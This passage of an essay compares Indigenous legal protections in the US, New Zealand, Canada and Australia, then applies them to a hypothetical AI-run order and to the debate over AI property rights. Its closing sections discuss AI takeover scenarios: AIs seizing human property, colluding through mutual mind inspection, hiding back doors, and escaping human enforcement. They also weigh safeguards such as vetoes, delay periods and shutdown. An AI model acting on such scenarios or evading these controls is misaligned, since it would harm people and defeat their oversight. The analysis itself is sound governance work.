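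In McGirt v. Oklahoma (2020), the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that the Creek reservation still existed. Oklahoma had argued that allotment, statehood in 1907 and a century of state prosecutions had ended it. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that only Congress can end a reservation and that it must do so clearly: "Because Congress has not said otherwise, we hold the government to its word." Congress had divided the Creek land and cut back the Creek government, but it had never ended the reservation.

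The Major Crimes Act had taken power from tribes, but in McGirt it kept the state from prosecuting. Courts went on to recognise the reservations of the Cherokee, Choctaw, Chickasaw, Seminole and Quapaw, according to Origins. The ruling changed who had jurisdiction over the land but not who owned it, so nobody lost a house or a farm. To gain autonomy in practice, tribes still had to prosecute many more people themselves. The Choctaw courts' caseload grew by 1,000 percent in six years, according to KGOU's *6 years post-McGirt ruling, Choctaw court system managing caseload expanded by 1,000%* (2026).

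Chief Justice John Roberts warned in his dissent that the ruling created "significant uncertainty" over the state's authority in matters from zoning to environmental law (quoted in Chen, *Toward Tribal Sovereignty*, 2021). Disputes followed, as Roberts predicted. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, one of the five justices in the majority, died two months after the ruling, and Amy Coney Barrett replaced her.

In Oklahoma v. Castro-Huerta (2022), the new majority ruled by 5 votes to 4 that states can prosecute non-Indians for crimes against Indians on reservations. Oklahoma had convicted the defendant, a non-Indian man, of neglecting his Cherokee stepdaughter. The majority reasoned that a reservation is part of the surrounding state, so state law applies there unless federal law displaces it. Worcester had presumed the opposite. Native victims may benefit from having a second prosecutor, but the ruling gave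 tribes no say in how the state uses this power.

The table shows roughly who can prosecute a crime on a reservation in Oklahoma.

| Accused | Victim | Who can prosecute |
|---|---|---|
| Indian | Anyone | The tribe, and the federal government for major crimes and some others |
| Non-Indian | Indian | The federal government and, since 2022, the state; the tribe only for domestic violence and a few other crimes |
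| Non-Indian | Non-Indian | The state |

In Haaland v. Brackeen (2023), Texas and several non-Indian families argued that Congress had no power to pass the Indian Child Welfare Act of 1978, which gives relatives and tribal families priority when state agencies place Native children. The Court upheld the law 7–2, relying on Congress's plenary power, the same doctrine it had used to rule against Lone Wolf. The doctrine now protected tribes because Congress's aims had changed. The Nation's *Neil Gorsuch May Be the Supreme Court's Fiercest Defender of Native Rights* notes that on the same day the justices ruled 8–1 that bankruptcy law overrides tribes' immunity from lawsuits.

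Brackeen left open whether the Act discriminates by race, because the challengers lacked legal standing to raise that question. A Minnesota couple who had fostered Native twins asked the Court to decide it in May 2026. Their petition was still pending in August, according to the Tribal Supreme Court Project's *Memorandum Update of Selected Cases During the October Term 2025* (2026). Two national Native organisations run the project to help tribes with Supreme Court cases.

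### Oklahoma since McGirt

The Supreme Court decided no Indian law case on its merits in either of the two terms before August 2026, which had last happened before 1970. Determining how far McGirt reaches has therefore fallen largely to lower courts and state officials.

Oklahoma has looked for groups of people whom McGirt might not cover. A district attorney, Matthew Ballard, charged Navajo, Chickasaw and Choctaw citizens with crimes on the Cherokee reservation. He argued that the state shares jurisdiction over Indians who don't belong to the tribe whose reservation they are on. The federal government and four tribal nations sued him. In January 2026, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Oklahoma ruled in *United States v. Ballard* (2026) that they had the right to sue. Ballard had suggested that they file supporting briefs in the state prosecutions instead, but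 the judge pointed out that courts don't have to consider such briefs.

The Cherokee, Choctaw and Chickasaw Nations (2026) argued to a federal appeals court in May that *McGirt*, not *Castro-Huerta*, governs state prosecutions of Indians. The court scheduled arguments for 17 November on the Muscogee Nation's authority over citizens of other tribes and on whether the Osage Nation still has a reservation (Pablo, 2026, *U.S. appeals court to hear two major Oklahoma tribal sovereignty cases*).

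Allotment has also affected these disputes. Alicia Stroble, a Muscogee citizen, works for her nation on tribal land and lives on privately owned land inside the reservation. Oklahoma's tax commission ruled that her home was not in Indian country, the legal term for reservations and certain other Native lands, so she owed state income tax. The state's supreme court agreed, and in April 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal.

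In October 2025, Oklahoma wildlife officials cited the Stroble decision when they told game wardens to ticket tribal citizens who hunted or fished without a state licence. The order applied to reservation land that the federal government does not hold in trust. The tribes have their own wildlife codes and issue their own licences. The Chickasaw, Choctaw and Cherokee Nations sued in November (HPPR, *3 tribes sue Gov. Kevin Stitt, Oklahoma wildlife officials*, 2025). Governor Kevin Stitt defended the order as "equal application of state law" (KRMG, *OK Supreme Court backs Drummond in tribal hunting, fishing rights dispute*, 2026).

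Oklahoma's attorney general, Gentner Drummond, sided with the tribes and promised to dismiss the cases. The governor asked the state supreme court to strike down Drummond's formal opinion, but in March 2026 the court refused and left the question to federal court (KGOU's *Oklahoma Supreme Court weighs in on tribal hunting, fishing rights dispute*). In June a federal judge let the tribes' lawsuits go ahead, finding that they had "colorable claims", meaning claims with enough basis for a court to consider (Owens (2026), in *Okla. Tribes' Hunting Rights Suits Can Fire Away, Judge Says*).

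Oklahoma officials asked a court to dismiss the Muscogee Nation's lawsuit, arguing that the nation had gone along with state hunting rules for more than a century (Hanson 2026, *Okla. Officials Look To Toss Creek Nation's Hunting Suit*). A similar argument defeated the Oneida. If courts accept the officials' argument, a state can gain a right by exercising power for long enough while a tribe is too weak to object.

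Oklahoma has had more success with environmental rules. In other states, the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or the tribe normally runs federal environmental programmes on tribal land. Congress made an exception for Oklahoma in 2005, in a late addition to a transport funding law. After McGirt, the state used that exception to ask for control of 26 programmes, including ones for air quality and drinking water, and the EPA agreed in October 2020. Earthjustice's *EPA Directs Oklahoma to Coordinate with Tribes* reports that in January 2025, days before Joe Biden left office, the agency replaced that approval with one that required the state to consult tribes.

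The Trump administration dropped the consultation requirement four months later. Its EPA head, Lee Zeldin, argued that the 2005 law did not allow the agency to require consultation (OK Energy Today, *EPA stands by Oklahoma Corporation Commission in environmental enforcement powers*, 2025). The Pawnee Nation sued, arguing among other things that the 2005 provision had expired in 2009. In October 2026 a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 against the Pawnee (Wild, *Court Upholds Environmental Protection Agency's Authority Over Tribal Lands in Oklahoma*, 2026). Judge Richard Federico dissented, arguing that the majority had failed to protect tribal sovereignty.

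Congress passed the 2005 provision when few people thought eastern Oklahoma was still reservation land. McGirt made that provision far more useful to the state, which could use it to limit part of what the tribes had just gained. Tribes don't always lose such cases. In August 2026 a federal judge set aside drilling permits on Pawnee land because federal agencies had not properly considered the environmental effects, according to *Oklahoma Federal Judge Sets Aside Oil, Gas Drilling Approvals On Pawnee Land* (Mealey's, 2026).

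### Wins and losses at the Supreme Court

Several people have counted how often tribes win at the Supreme Court. Turtle Talk's *Supreme Court Outcomes* is a list by the law professor Matthew Fletcher, who counts ties as losses. The Federal Bar Association (2015) grouped cases by chief justice. For *Hope for Indian Tribes in the U.S. Supreme Court*, Berger (2017) searched a legal database for cases that distinctly affected tribes. The paper also reports an earlier study by David Getches. The most recent count is in the Tribal Supreme Court Project's *25th Anniversary Report* (2026).

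| Count | Period | Tribal side won | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle Talk | 1959–1987 | 49 of 82 | 60% |
| Getches, as reported by Berger | 1969–1986 | not given | 58% |
| Federal Bar Association | 1976–1986 | 24 of 52 | 46% |
| Getches, as reported by Berger | 1986–2000 | not given | 23% |
| Turtle Talk | 1987–2005 | 12 of 48 | 25% |
| Federal Bar Association | 1987–2005 | 15 of 52 | 29% |
| Berger | 1990–2015 | 11.5 of 49 | 23.5% |
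| Tribal Supreme Court Project | 2015–2024 terms | 14 of 20 | 70% |

The counts include different cases, but they all show a steep fall after the mid-1980s. The project's figure for the recent recovery is a little too high, because its 14 wins include a case from 2014 and a 4–4 tie. Without those two, tribes won 12 of 18. The wins also include a ruling that let federal prosecutors try a Native man twice for the same act, once under tribal law and once under federal law. The man lost, but the ruling was a win for tribal sovereignty because it treated the tribe's law as that of a separate government.

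A win rate also depends on which cases the Court agrees to hear. Berger cites a study by Fletcher of appeals filed between 1987 and 1993. The justices accepted 1 of 93 from the tribal side, but 14 of 37 that states and local governments brought against tribal interests. So in many of the cases the Court heard, tribes had already won in a lower court. Tribes would have lost ground even if they had won half of these cases.

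The fall may also reflect what tribes were asking for. As they exercised more authority over non-members, more disputes about that authority reached the Court, which was much less sympathetic to tribes in those cases than in disputes about their own members. Justice Gorsuch, who joined the Court in 2017, is probably a large part of the reason for the recovery. Tribes won 10 of the 14 cases he took part in, and he was in the majority in nine of those wins. The project gives some credit to its own work, but it was founded in 2001, and tribes went several terms after 2005 without a win.

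### Whether the law made a difference

Williams thinks the United States came to dominate Native peoples more through diplomacy and law than through conquest, and that they resisted armies better than they resisted legal change. On this view, law mostly served conquest. No ruling stopped settlers for long when they badly wanted land. The Cherokee won their case but lost their land within a few years, and the Court let Congress ignore a clear safeguard in the Kiowa's treaty.

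Fighting did not work much better. The Seminole of Florida fought the army for nearly seven years, and most of them still had to move west. In both nations, a minority managed to stay.

The opposing view is that old legal doctrines survived long enough to make recovery possible. Williams acknowledges that Marshall's more favourable statements helped tribes in the twentieth century. McGirt depended on nineteenth-century treaties that Congress had never fully cancelled. According to an essay on SCOTUSblog, Gorsuch argues throughout his major opinions in favour of tribes that the government broke its promises and the Court has to put that right. He could not have made this argument if the promises had not been written down.

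The Chinook Indian Nation of the Pacific Northwest lacks that kind of legal status. It sued for federal recognition, but the courts held that recognition was a political question they could not decide. In March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The Chinook therefore have no reservation boundary for a court to restore.

The first view seems right about the original losses, and the second about recovery. Law did little to protect tribes between 1830 and 1934, but it preserved claims that some of them could use later. Those claims were not enough by themselves. The Oneida, like the Creek, had an old treaty and a reservation that Congress had never clearly abolished, but they lost in 2005. The Creek won in 2020 by one vote, and the Court might well have decided their case differently a few months later.

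Recovery was also easier when no one had to give land back. The Supreme Court could restore the Creek reservation without evicting any homeowners, but it has never returned the Black Hills to the Sioux.

None of these victories removed Congress's plenary power. Gorsuch acknowledged in McGirt that Congress could still break its promises to the Creek by passing a law. Congress can also take away smaller protections without abolishing a reservation. In December 2026, tribal leaders condemned a new law that speeds up permits for energy projects and limits consultation with tribes, while Oklahoma officials praised it (Pablo (2026), in *Oklahoma officials praise, while tribal leaders pan consultation provisions*).

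## Why some legal protections held in New Zealand, Canada and Australia

Indigenous protections in New Zealand, Canada and Australia rest on different legal foundations. Some of these protections are much harder for legislators to remove than tribal rights are for Congress. The three countries' history helps show how much the legal foundation matters.

The weakest foundation for a protection is a political convention, which governments follow although no law requires it. A statute is stronger, but a simple majority of legislators can repeal it. Changing a constitution usually takes a much larger majority or a referendum. A protection is entrenched when an ordinary majority cannot easily repeal it. A negotiated treaty has no fixed place in this order because its strength in court depends on whether a statute or a constitution backs it.

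Some protections last only because nobody powerful has tried to remove them. The most informative cases are therefore those where a government, or most voters, wanted to remove one.

### New Zealand

The Treaty of Waitangi was at first close to a convention, because neither its Māori text nor its English text became part of New Zealand law and the Crown's promises depended on its honour. All but about 40 of the chiefs who signed the Treaty signed the Māori text, which gave the Crown governance rather than sovereignty.

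In 1877 the Māori leader Wi Parata sued the Bishop of Wellington for the return of land that Parata's people had given for a school the church never built. Chief Justice James Prendergast rejected the claim. He called the Treaty of Waitangi "a simple nullity" as a transfer of sovereignty, because in his view Māori had no political body capable of making one. The Privy Council in London, then New Zealand's highest court, later rejected some of his reasoning. But in 1941 it confirmed that courts could not enforce the treaty unless Parliament had written it into a statute.

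New Zealand's Parliament created the Waitangi Tribunal in 1975, the same year Māori held a long march to protest the loss of their land. The 1975 Act refers to the "principles" of the Treaty of Waitangi, so Parliament did not have to choose between the treaty's English and Māori texts. At first the Tribunal could investigate only new breaches of the treaty, but a 1985 law let it investigate breaches dating back to 1840. Most of its findings are recommendations that the government can ignore.

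Those principles gained real force in 1987. The government was about to transfer millions of hectares to new state-owned companies, which could then have sold land that Māori were claiming. The New Zealand Maori Council went to court, relying on one sentence in the State-Owned Enterprises Act of 1986 that barred the Crown from acting inconsistently with the treaty's principles. In the Lands case, all five appeal judges held that the transfers could not go ahead without safeguards for Māori claims. The government then negotiated safeguards, and a 1988 law let the Tribunal order the return of transferred land.

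Parliament can take away rights that it grants by statute. In 2003 the Court of Appeal held that Māori could ask the Māori Land Court to recognise customary ownership of the foreshore and seabed. Many other New Zealanders feared losing access to beaches. About 15,000 people marched to Parliament in May 2004 to defend Māori claims, but that November Parliament made the Crown the owner. Tariana Turia, a minister, had left the governing Labour Party over the issue and co-founded the Māori Party. That party later supported a National-led government, which replaced the law in 2011 and let Māori seek customary title again. In October 2025 Parliament tightened the test for getting it.

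The Treaty Principles Bill was a more direct attack. Act, a small party in the governing coalition, proposed replacing the principles that judges and the Tribunal had developed with three new ones. These would have given the government full power to govern, guaranteed everyone equality before the law, and limited distinct Māori rights to those provided in treaty settlements. The bill needed approval in a referendum to take effect. In November 2024 about 42,000 people marched on Parliament against it, and about 90 percent of the 300,000 written submissions opposed it. In April 2025 Parliament voted it down by 112 to 11.

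The march was probably not the main reason for the defeat. Act's larger partner, National, had promised to support the bill only as far as a committee inquiry and had said before the march that it would not support it beyond that. Protest may still have made it harder for National to change its mind.

The same coalition removed other protections without much difficulty. In February 2024 it rushed through a law abolishing the Māori Health Authority, a public agency less than two years old. The Tribunal had scheduled an urgent hearing on the plan, but it loses jurisdiction once the government introduces a bill. The government did so two days before the hearing. Another law made many councils hold referendums on their Māori wards, which are council seats elected by voters on the Māori electoral roll. In October 2025 voters in 24 of 42 districts chose to remove them.

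The Tribunal itself is now in some danger. In the November 2026 election, the three coalition parties won 65 of 130 seats, one short of a majority, according to MacManus (2026), in *The final 2026 election results are in, but who actually won?* They need the seven members of Opportunity, a centrist party new to Parliament. Act campaigned on "winding up" the Tribunal, while Opportunity has made leaving it alone a condition of its support, as Chapman (2026) reports in *Untangling the spider’s web of coalition negotiations*. A government is unlikely before the new year, according to Oliver (2026), in *Kingmaker or spoiler?*

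Act has only 13 seats, so it would need other parties' votes to abolish the Tribunal. But a simple majority could end the 51-year-old institution, and one small party's bargaining may decide whether anyone tries. The journalist Tahana (2026), in *A lot now weighs on a few shoulders*, describes the relationship between the Crown and Māori as the worst in generations. But Māori have more representation in Parliament than they once did. *New Maori generation seeks to reshape New Zealand's political landscape* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that preliminary results pointed to at least nine new Māori members, including a lawyer who had campaigned to defend the treaty.

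### Canada

Canada's main protection for Aboriginal and treaty rights, section 35 of the 1982 constitution, came out of a political bargain. Around 1980, when Pierre Trudeau's government wanted to take control of the constitution from the British Parliament, Indigenous activists chartered trains from Vancouver to Ottawa and sent delegations to the United Nations and Europe. Politicians agreed to a clause on Aboriginal rights, dropped it in November 1981 to get a deal with the provinces, and restored it within weeks after protests. Some premiers insisted on limiting the clause to "existing" rights.

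Removing section 35 from Canada's constitution would require the agreement of the federal Parliament and at least seven provinces that together have at least half the country's population. Governments can use the notwithstanding clause to override many other constitutional rights for five years at a time, but the clause does not apply to section 35.

The section mentions no exceptions, but judges created some. Ronald Sparrow, a Musqueam man from British Columbia, faced prosecution for fishing with a longer net than his people's licence allowed. In R. v. Sparrow (1990), the Supreme Court of Canada used his case to set out a test:

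1. The Indigenous side proves that the right existed. The right survives unless the government can show that it had clearly extinguished it before 1982.
2. The Indigenous side shows that a law infringes the right, for instance by causing undue hardship.
3. The government can then justify the infringement. It needs a valid aim, such as conserving fish, and it must act consistently with its duty to the Indigenous people. Judges may ask whether it consulted them, infringed the right as little as possible and offered fair compensation.

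Much depends on what counts as a valid aim. In Delgamuukw v. British Columbia (1997), the court suggested that farming, forestry, mining, hydroelectric power and the settlement of newcomers could all qualify. Settlers had originally wanted the land for much the same purposes. In the Fosen case, Norway's Supreme Court refused to weigh a minority's protected right against the majority's needs in this way.

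Section 35 has nevertheless given some nations real control over land. The Tsilhqot'in of central British Columbia went to court after the province licensed logging in their territory in 1983. In 2014 the Supreme Court declared that they held Aboriginal title to about 1,750 square kilometres, the first such declaration in Canada. Title includes the right to decide how the land is used and to profit from it. The province must now get the nation's consent for projects there or justify going ahead without it, and it cannot justify a use that would deprive future generations of the land's benefit.

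Modern treaties have the same constitutional protection. A treaty that took effect in 2000 gave the Nisga'a Nation in northern British Columbia about 2,000 square kilometres and lawmaking powers that prevail over provincial law on some subjects. Gordon Campbell, then the province's opposition leader, sued to have the treaty's self-government provisions declared unconstitutional and lost. He became premier in 2001 with 77 of 79 seats, dropped the appeal and held a referendum on principles for future treaties. The Nisga'a treaty stayed in force, and no provincial majority could have repealed its constitutional protection alone.

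The Cowichan case will test section 35 much harder, because it concerns land in a city. In August 2025 Justice Barbara Young of the British Columbia Supreme Court ruled that the Cowichan hold Aboriginal title to part of Richmond, near Vancouver, where their ancestors had a summer fishing village. The title covers Crown, city and private land, and Young held that the Crown had unjustifiably infringed it by granting private titles, as Powless (2026) explains in *B.C. landowner loses bid to reopen landmark Cowichan Aboriginal title case*. The Cowichan had not asked her to cancel the private titles. She declared most of the city's and the federal government's titles there invalid, but suspended that declaration for 18 months to allow for negotiations.

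The federal and provincial governments, the city and two other First Nations appealed. Richmond's mayor wrote to residents that the ruling might compromise their ownership, and *Why We All Win with the Cowichan Decision* (Boon, 2026) refers to a year of panic over property rights. Montrose Properties, the area's largest landowner, with about 120 hectares of industrial land, asked to reopen the case. In June 2026 Young refused, calling the attempt an "abuse of process" after a 513-day trial (Gupta, 2026, *First Nation chief says landowner waited too long to challenge Cowichan title*).

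Canadian courts disagree about Aboriginal title to private land. In December 2025 New Brunswick's appeal court ruled that the Wolastoqey Nation could not get a declaration of title over privately owned land. Higher courts could therefore narrow section 35 considerably without a constitutional amendment, as American judges narrowed tribal rights.

### Australia

Australia's constitution gives Aboriginal peoples no right to govern themselves. In 1982 Eddie Mabo and other Meriam people from the Torres Strait sued for recognition of their rights to their land. Queensland nearly stopped the case in 1985 by passing a law declaring that any such rights had already ended and that no compensation was due. In 1988 the High Court struck that law down by 4 votes to 3 because it conflicted with the federal Racial Discrimination Act of 1975. The Meriam won the Mabo case in 1992, when the court recognised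 native title for the first time.

A federal statute saved the case because federal law overrides state law in Australia. The statute offers much less protection against the federal Parliament, which can suspend the statute, as it did for the Northern Territory Intervention of 2007.

Native title was weak from the start, because the court in Mabo held that governments could extinguish it by granting the land to someone else. In 1996 the High Court ruled that it could coexist with pastoral leases, which ranchers hold over about 40 percent of the country. John Howard's government responded in 1998 with amendments that confirmed that many other kinds of title had extinguished it and reduced claimants' right to negotiate over mining and development. In 1999 a UN committee found that the amended law discriminated by race, but the government rejected the finding.

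Native title survived the 1998 cuts. Courts have since recognised some form of it over more than 40 percent of Australia, though holders often have to share the land with ranchers. In 2025 the High Court held that the constitution's guarantee of "just terms" for property covers native title. The federal government can still extinguish it, but has to pay compensation.

Indigenous political bodies have had less protection than land. Australia's elected Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Commission ran national programmes from 1990 until 2005, when Parliament abolished it with both major parties' support. Partly because of this, Indigenous leaders later asked for a body guaranteed by the constitution. Their proposed Voice would only have advised Parliament and the government. In October 2023 about 60 percent of voters rejected it, including a majority in every state.

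Support for other Indigenous bodies weakened after the referendum. Newly elected governments in Queensland and the Northern Territory abandoned their treaty processes, although South Australia's First Nations Voice survived an attempt to repeal it (Hobbs and Neudorf, 2025, *Lawmaking by a First Peoples’ Representative Body*). In Victoria, the Liberal and National parties had promised to work on a treaty but withdrew their support in 2024, as a member recalled in a parliamentary debate (Parliament of Victoria, 2025).

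Victoria's Labor government signed a treaty with the elected First Peoples' Assembly on 13 November 2025. *Treaty-Making in Australia and Considerations for Canada* (Hamilton and Hobbs, 2025) calls it the first formal Indigenous treaty negotiated in Australian history. An accompanying Act made the Assembly a "permanent, legislated body", according to the Victorian Government's *Victoria's Statewide Treaty*.

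A year later, the Liberal–National coalition won the state election, with 62 of 88 lower-house seats secured by 30 November. One Nation, another conservative party, will probably hold the balance of power in the upper house. The new premier, Jess Wilson, plans to scrap the treaty within three months. A pollster quoted in The Queenslander's *Premier launches laws blitz buoyed by election record* (2026) expects the repeal to "sail through" and doubts that even Labor will oppose it.

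Repealing one law would not abolish all the treaty's institutions, because they rest on different laws. The Act of 2025 supports the Assembly and two bodies that monitor the government and continue a truth-telling process. A separate Act of 2022 set up the Treaty Authority, an independent umpire for negotiations. The Self-Determination Fund, which pays for First Peoples to take part in negotiations, is a charitable trust meant to last forever, as Harry Hobbs explains in the Australian Human Rights Institute's *The new Victorian government has vowed to repeal the First Nations Treaty*. The government could probably stop paying into the trust more easily than it could take back money already there.

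Jabri Markwell (2026), in *Jess Wilson plans to repeal the Treaty*, argues that repealing Victoria's Treaty could breach racial discrimination law. The 1988 ruling against Queensland shows that a state law can fail on that ground. But a court would probably accept repeal more readily, because Victoria would be closing institutions it had recently created, while Queensland was trying to extinguish land rights the Meriam had held since before colonisation.

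### Which protections survived

The table compares protections at each level after somebody powerful turned against them.

| Protection | Foundation | Challenge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-party support for a treaty in Victoria | Convention | Opposition parties, 2024 | Ended by announcement |
| Māori seats in Parliament | Ordinary statute | National, 2008 | Survived |
| Māori Health Authority | Ordinary statute | New coalition, 2024 | Abolished |
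| Native title in Australia | Court rulings and ordinary statute | Federal government, 1998 | Cut back |
| Nisga'a self-government | Treaty with constitutional protection | Provincial opposition leader, then premier | Survived |
| Victoria's Statewide Treaty | Treaty with an ordinary statute behind it | New state government, 2026 | Repeal planned |

The two treaties differ most in how hard they are to repeal. Difficulty of repeal doesn't fully explain why protections last, though, because the Māori seats have existed since 1867 and a simple majority in Parliament could abolish them. New Zealand's electoral law requires a referendum or a 75 percent vote in Parliament to change the voting age or the secret ballot, but Parliament chose not to protect the Māori seats in the same way. The National Party promised in 2008 to abolish the seats, then dropped the plan in return for the Māori Party's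 support.

Entrenchment can also work against a weaker party. Australians have approved only 8 of 45 proposed constitutional amendments, so the rules that would have protected the Voice also made it very hard to create.

Independent courts produced many of the gains, including those in the Lands case, Mabo and Tsilhqot'in. But independent judges can also rule against the weaker party, as Prendergast did in 1877 when he dismissed the treaty without any government ordering him to. Even a favourable ruling may only delay a loss, as when New Zealand's Parliament overrode the foreshore decision within a year and a half.

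Allies inside the majority can protect a group that has no legal veto, as when National refused to support the Treaty Principles Bill. But the Voice lost heavily even though Australia's federal government and many large companies and churches backed it. Within a few years, Victoria's opposition went from supporting a treaty to promising to repeal it.

Mass protest probably helped restore section 35 in 1981, when Trudeau's government was seeking support for its constitutional plans. The foreshore march of 2004 did not stop a government that thought most voters disagreed with the marchers. Protest seems to work best when the people in power are already divided or need something from the protesters.

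Foreign scrutiny has a weaker record. In 1981 a UN committee found that Canada had wronged Sandra Lovelace, a Maliseet woman who had lost her legal status as an Indian by marrying a non-Indian man. Canada changed the law in 1985, but by then its own constitution guaranteed equality for women, so the UN finding may not have been decisive. Australia rejected similar criticism of its 1998 native title law.

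Legal protections can also become harder to remove once people have relied on them for a long time. New Zealand governments have paid tribes to settle historical claims since the 1990s, including NZ$170 million each to Waikato-Tainui and Ngāi Tahu, and even the Treaty Principles Bill exempted these settlements. But Australia's Parliament abolished the Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Commission after 15 years. Reliance can also work against Indigenous claims. Ranchers relied on their leases, and homeowners in Richmond rely on titles that the Crown should arguably never have granted.

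These explanations overlap, and there are too few cases to separate them. Entrenchment gives courts something to enforce, for example, while protest can win or keep allies. The best single predictor may be what the majority thinks it stands to lose. New Zealanders worried about beaches and Australians about ranches, and in both countries Parliament cut back Indigenous rights. Section 35 has not yet faced a comparable test, since the Tsilhqot'in title area had few other residents. If the Cowichan ruling survives on appeal and Canadian politicians leave it alone, that would be much stronger evidence for entrenchment than the previous four decades provided.

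### An equivalent protection against an AI-run order

In all three countries, the people who upheld Indigenous protections mostly came from the society those protections restrained, and included judges, coalition partners and some voters. In the hypothetical country that AI systems administer, people would need either a protection that worked without such help or a way to ensure that the help existed.

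First, people would need a veto over changes to the protection. The Nisga'a have one, since amending their treaty generally requires their consent. A referendum would give people a similar veto, but only if they could count the votes without the AI systems. The veto would also have to cover indirect changes, such as redefining which decisions are protected.

Second, the exceptions would have to be very narrow. Under a test like Sparrow's, the stronger party may infringe a right if it has a good enough reason, and a highly capable AI could find a plausible reason for almost anything. A fixed rule would be safer, for example that people can always dismiss a system or reverse its decision. People might sometimes use such a rule to block something that would have helped them. That risk seems worth accepting for a few basic powers, but not for every administrative decision.

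People would also need time to object. The Lands case succeeded because the judges acted before the companies could sell the land. The Māori Health Authority's supporters lost their chance to be heard because the government introduced its bill two days before the hearing. AI systems could move much faster than any government, so important changes would have to wait for a fixed period in which people could examine and stop them.

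Enforcement is harder. A human court would need staff who could carry out its rulings by hand, such as engineers able to cut the power to a data centre. This works only while people still run the power stations or can take them back. Otherwise, the court could issue rulings but not enforce them, like the US Supreme Court after Worcester v. Georgia.

Rival AI systems with different owners could also enforce the protection, much as Opportunity may protect the Waitangi Tribunal by withholding its seven votes. They would need independent access to records and machinery, and a reason to side with people. If they could gain more by dividing control among themselves, people would have little protection.

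Developers could instead build AI systems that refuse to carry out a breach. These systems would act like allies inside the majority, and they could be very effective because an administration needs its systems to follow orders. But a company or government that could retrain them might remove the refusal, just as party leaders in Victoria withdrew their support for a treaty. Nobody should therefore be able to retrain all of these systems at once without the agreement of others.

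Ordinary courts and voters might still be enough to restrain an AI-empowered company or government for a while, especially if the company depended on human staff or the government feared losing an election. A law would do little to restrain AI systems acting for themselves unless people could also physically stop them. In either case, people would do better to seek entrenched legal protections early. Indigenous activists won section 35 while Canada's government was seeking support for a constitution of its own. People have similar bargaining power over AI developers only as long as those developers need their work, purchases or permission.

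## Whether AI systems would respect human property

Laws that protect people from a stronger party usually need someone inside that party to uphold them. AI systems that owned property might uphold property law out of self-interest, leaving people's land, shares and savings alone because theft on that scale would make every owner less secure.

Guive Assadi develops this argument in *The case for AI property rights*. Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI labs, proposes that AI systems with lasting goals should be free to earn wages, make contracts and own land or shares. Salib and Goldstein's similar proposal relies on AIs wanting to buy human labour, but Assadi's does not, because people could live off what they own even if they did no useful work.

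The argument has four steps:

1. Every complex economy depends on secure property.
2. AIs that owned property would depend on that security too.
3. If some AIs seized everything people owned, the other AIs would fear being next. They would work and invest less, and might turn on one another.
4. AIs would therefore leave human property alone, even if they could take it easily and no longer needed people.

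For the first step, Assadi points to the Bolsheviks, who nationalised industry and requisitioned crops between 1918 and 1921. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, Assadi says industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent, though a civil war caused some of the decline. For the third step, Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't take Alaskans' roughly $1 trillion in property. Those states could amend the constitution and would easily win a war, but then no state's property would be safe.

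A rough calculation shows how much fear the argument needs. Suppose people own a share *h* of all wealth, and the AIs seize it and divide it in proportion to what each already has. Each AI's wealth is then multiplied by 1/(1 − *h*). But the seizure also creates a chance *q* that an AI will later lose everything in the same way. The AIs gain on average only if:

*q* < *h*

If people own 20 percent of everything, the AIs hold back from taking it only if each expects more than a 20 percent chance of being robbed later, whereas if people own 1 percent, a risk slightly above 1 percent is enough. People would become safer as their share shrank, provided the AIs still saw the theft as a threat to themselves. Lost production would give the AIs another reason to hold back.

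Filan objected that AIs could cut off anyone who does no useful work. Assadi replied that AI will keep improving, so an AI that is useful today will one day be obsolete and want to keep its savings. Even the strongest AIs might refrain, because weaker AIs they relied on could go on strike.

Filan also worried about a chain reaction. If each of 200 AIs independently has a 0.5 percent chance of seizing some human property, the chance that at least one does so is about 63 percent. Once one does, the others have less reason to hold back. Assadi found this "somewhat concerning" but thought that AIs might police one another.

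### Assadi's conditions

Assadi's argument requires several AIs, because a single AI that could do everything alone would not need anyone's trust. It also requires that the AIs coordinate imperfectly, because AIs that could always act together would not need property rights to keep the peace among themselves. Assadi expects them to coordinate better than people do, but not perfectly, since they could still hide information and break promises. For example, they might jointly build a "treaty bot" to enforce a deal, but one of them could hide a back door in it.

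Finally, AI has to enter the economy gradually, so that AIs acquire property under human law while they still need people. Assadi puts the chance of a sudden, self-reinforcing jump in AI software at 5 to 10 percent, but that estimate dates from around the start of 2026, and AI has advanced quickly since. Assadi puts the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10 percent if the world adopts the proposal, and perhaps twice that if it does not.

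### Property rights for insiders only

AIs might instead respect only one another's property, according to *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which warns that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Nobody who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen concludes that the farmer is a thief. Similarly, an AI that robbed people might not alarm other AIs. In the calculation above, *q* would then be close to zero, and an AI would gain from robbing people however little they owned.

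Two AIs might also be able to inspect each other's minds to check for honesty, or build a third AI that both trusted. People could not join a deal secured this way, because they could not tell a trustworthy design from a trap. The page compares human ownership of a world run by AIs to a city whose laws give mice most of the property. The human residents would soon find a way around those laws.

Assadi thinks people don't trade with animals mainly because animals cannot understand an offer. People can, so AIs could deal with them at whatever level they understood. Amazon is far more sophisticated than someone selling ice cream on a beach, but it doesn't rob the ice cream seller. The comparison is limited, because the seller and Amazon's managers live under the same government, and the seller can vote for it. Native nations are a better test, because they understood trade and did business with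 settlers for generations but had no vote in the settlers' governments.

### Johnson v. M'Intosh

In 1773 and 1775, groups of speculators bought large tracts in what is now the American Midwest from the Illinois and Piankeshaw nations. About thirty years later, the Piankeshaw signed a treaty ceding to the United States land they had already sold to the speculators, according to Watson's *Buying America from the Indians*. The government sold some of the land to William McIntosh, and heirs to the speculators' claims sued. The Supreme Court had to decide whether American courts could recognise a title that private buyers had acquired directly from Native nations.

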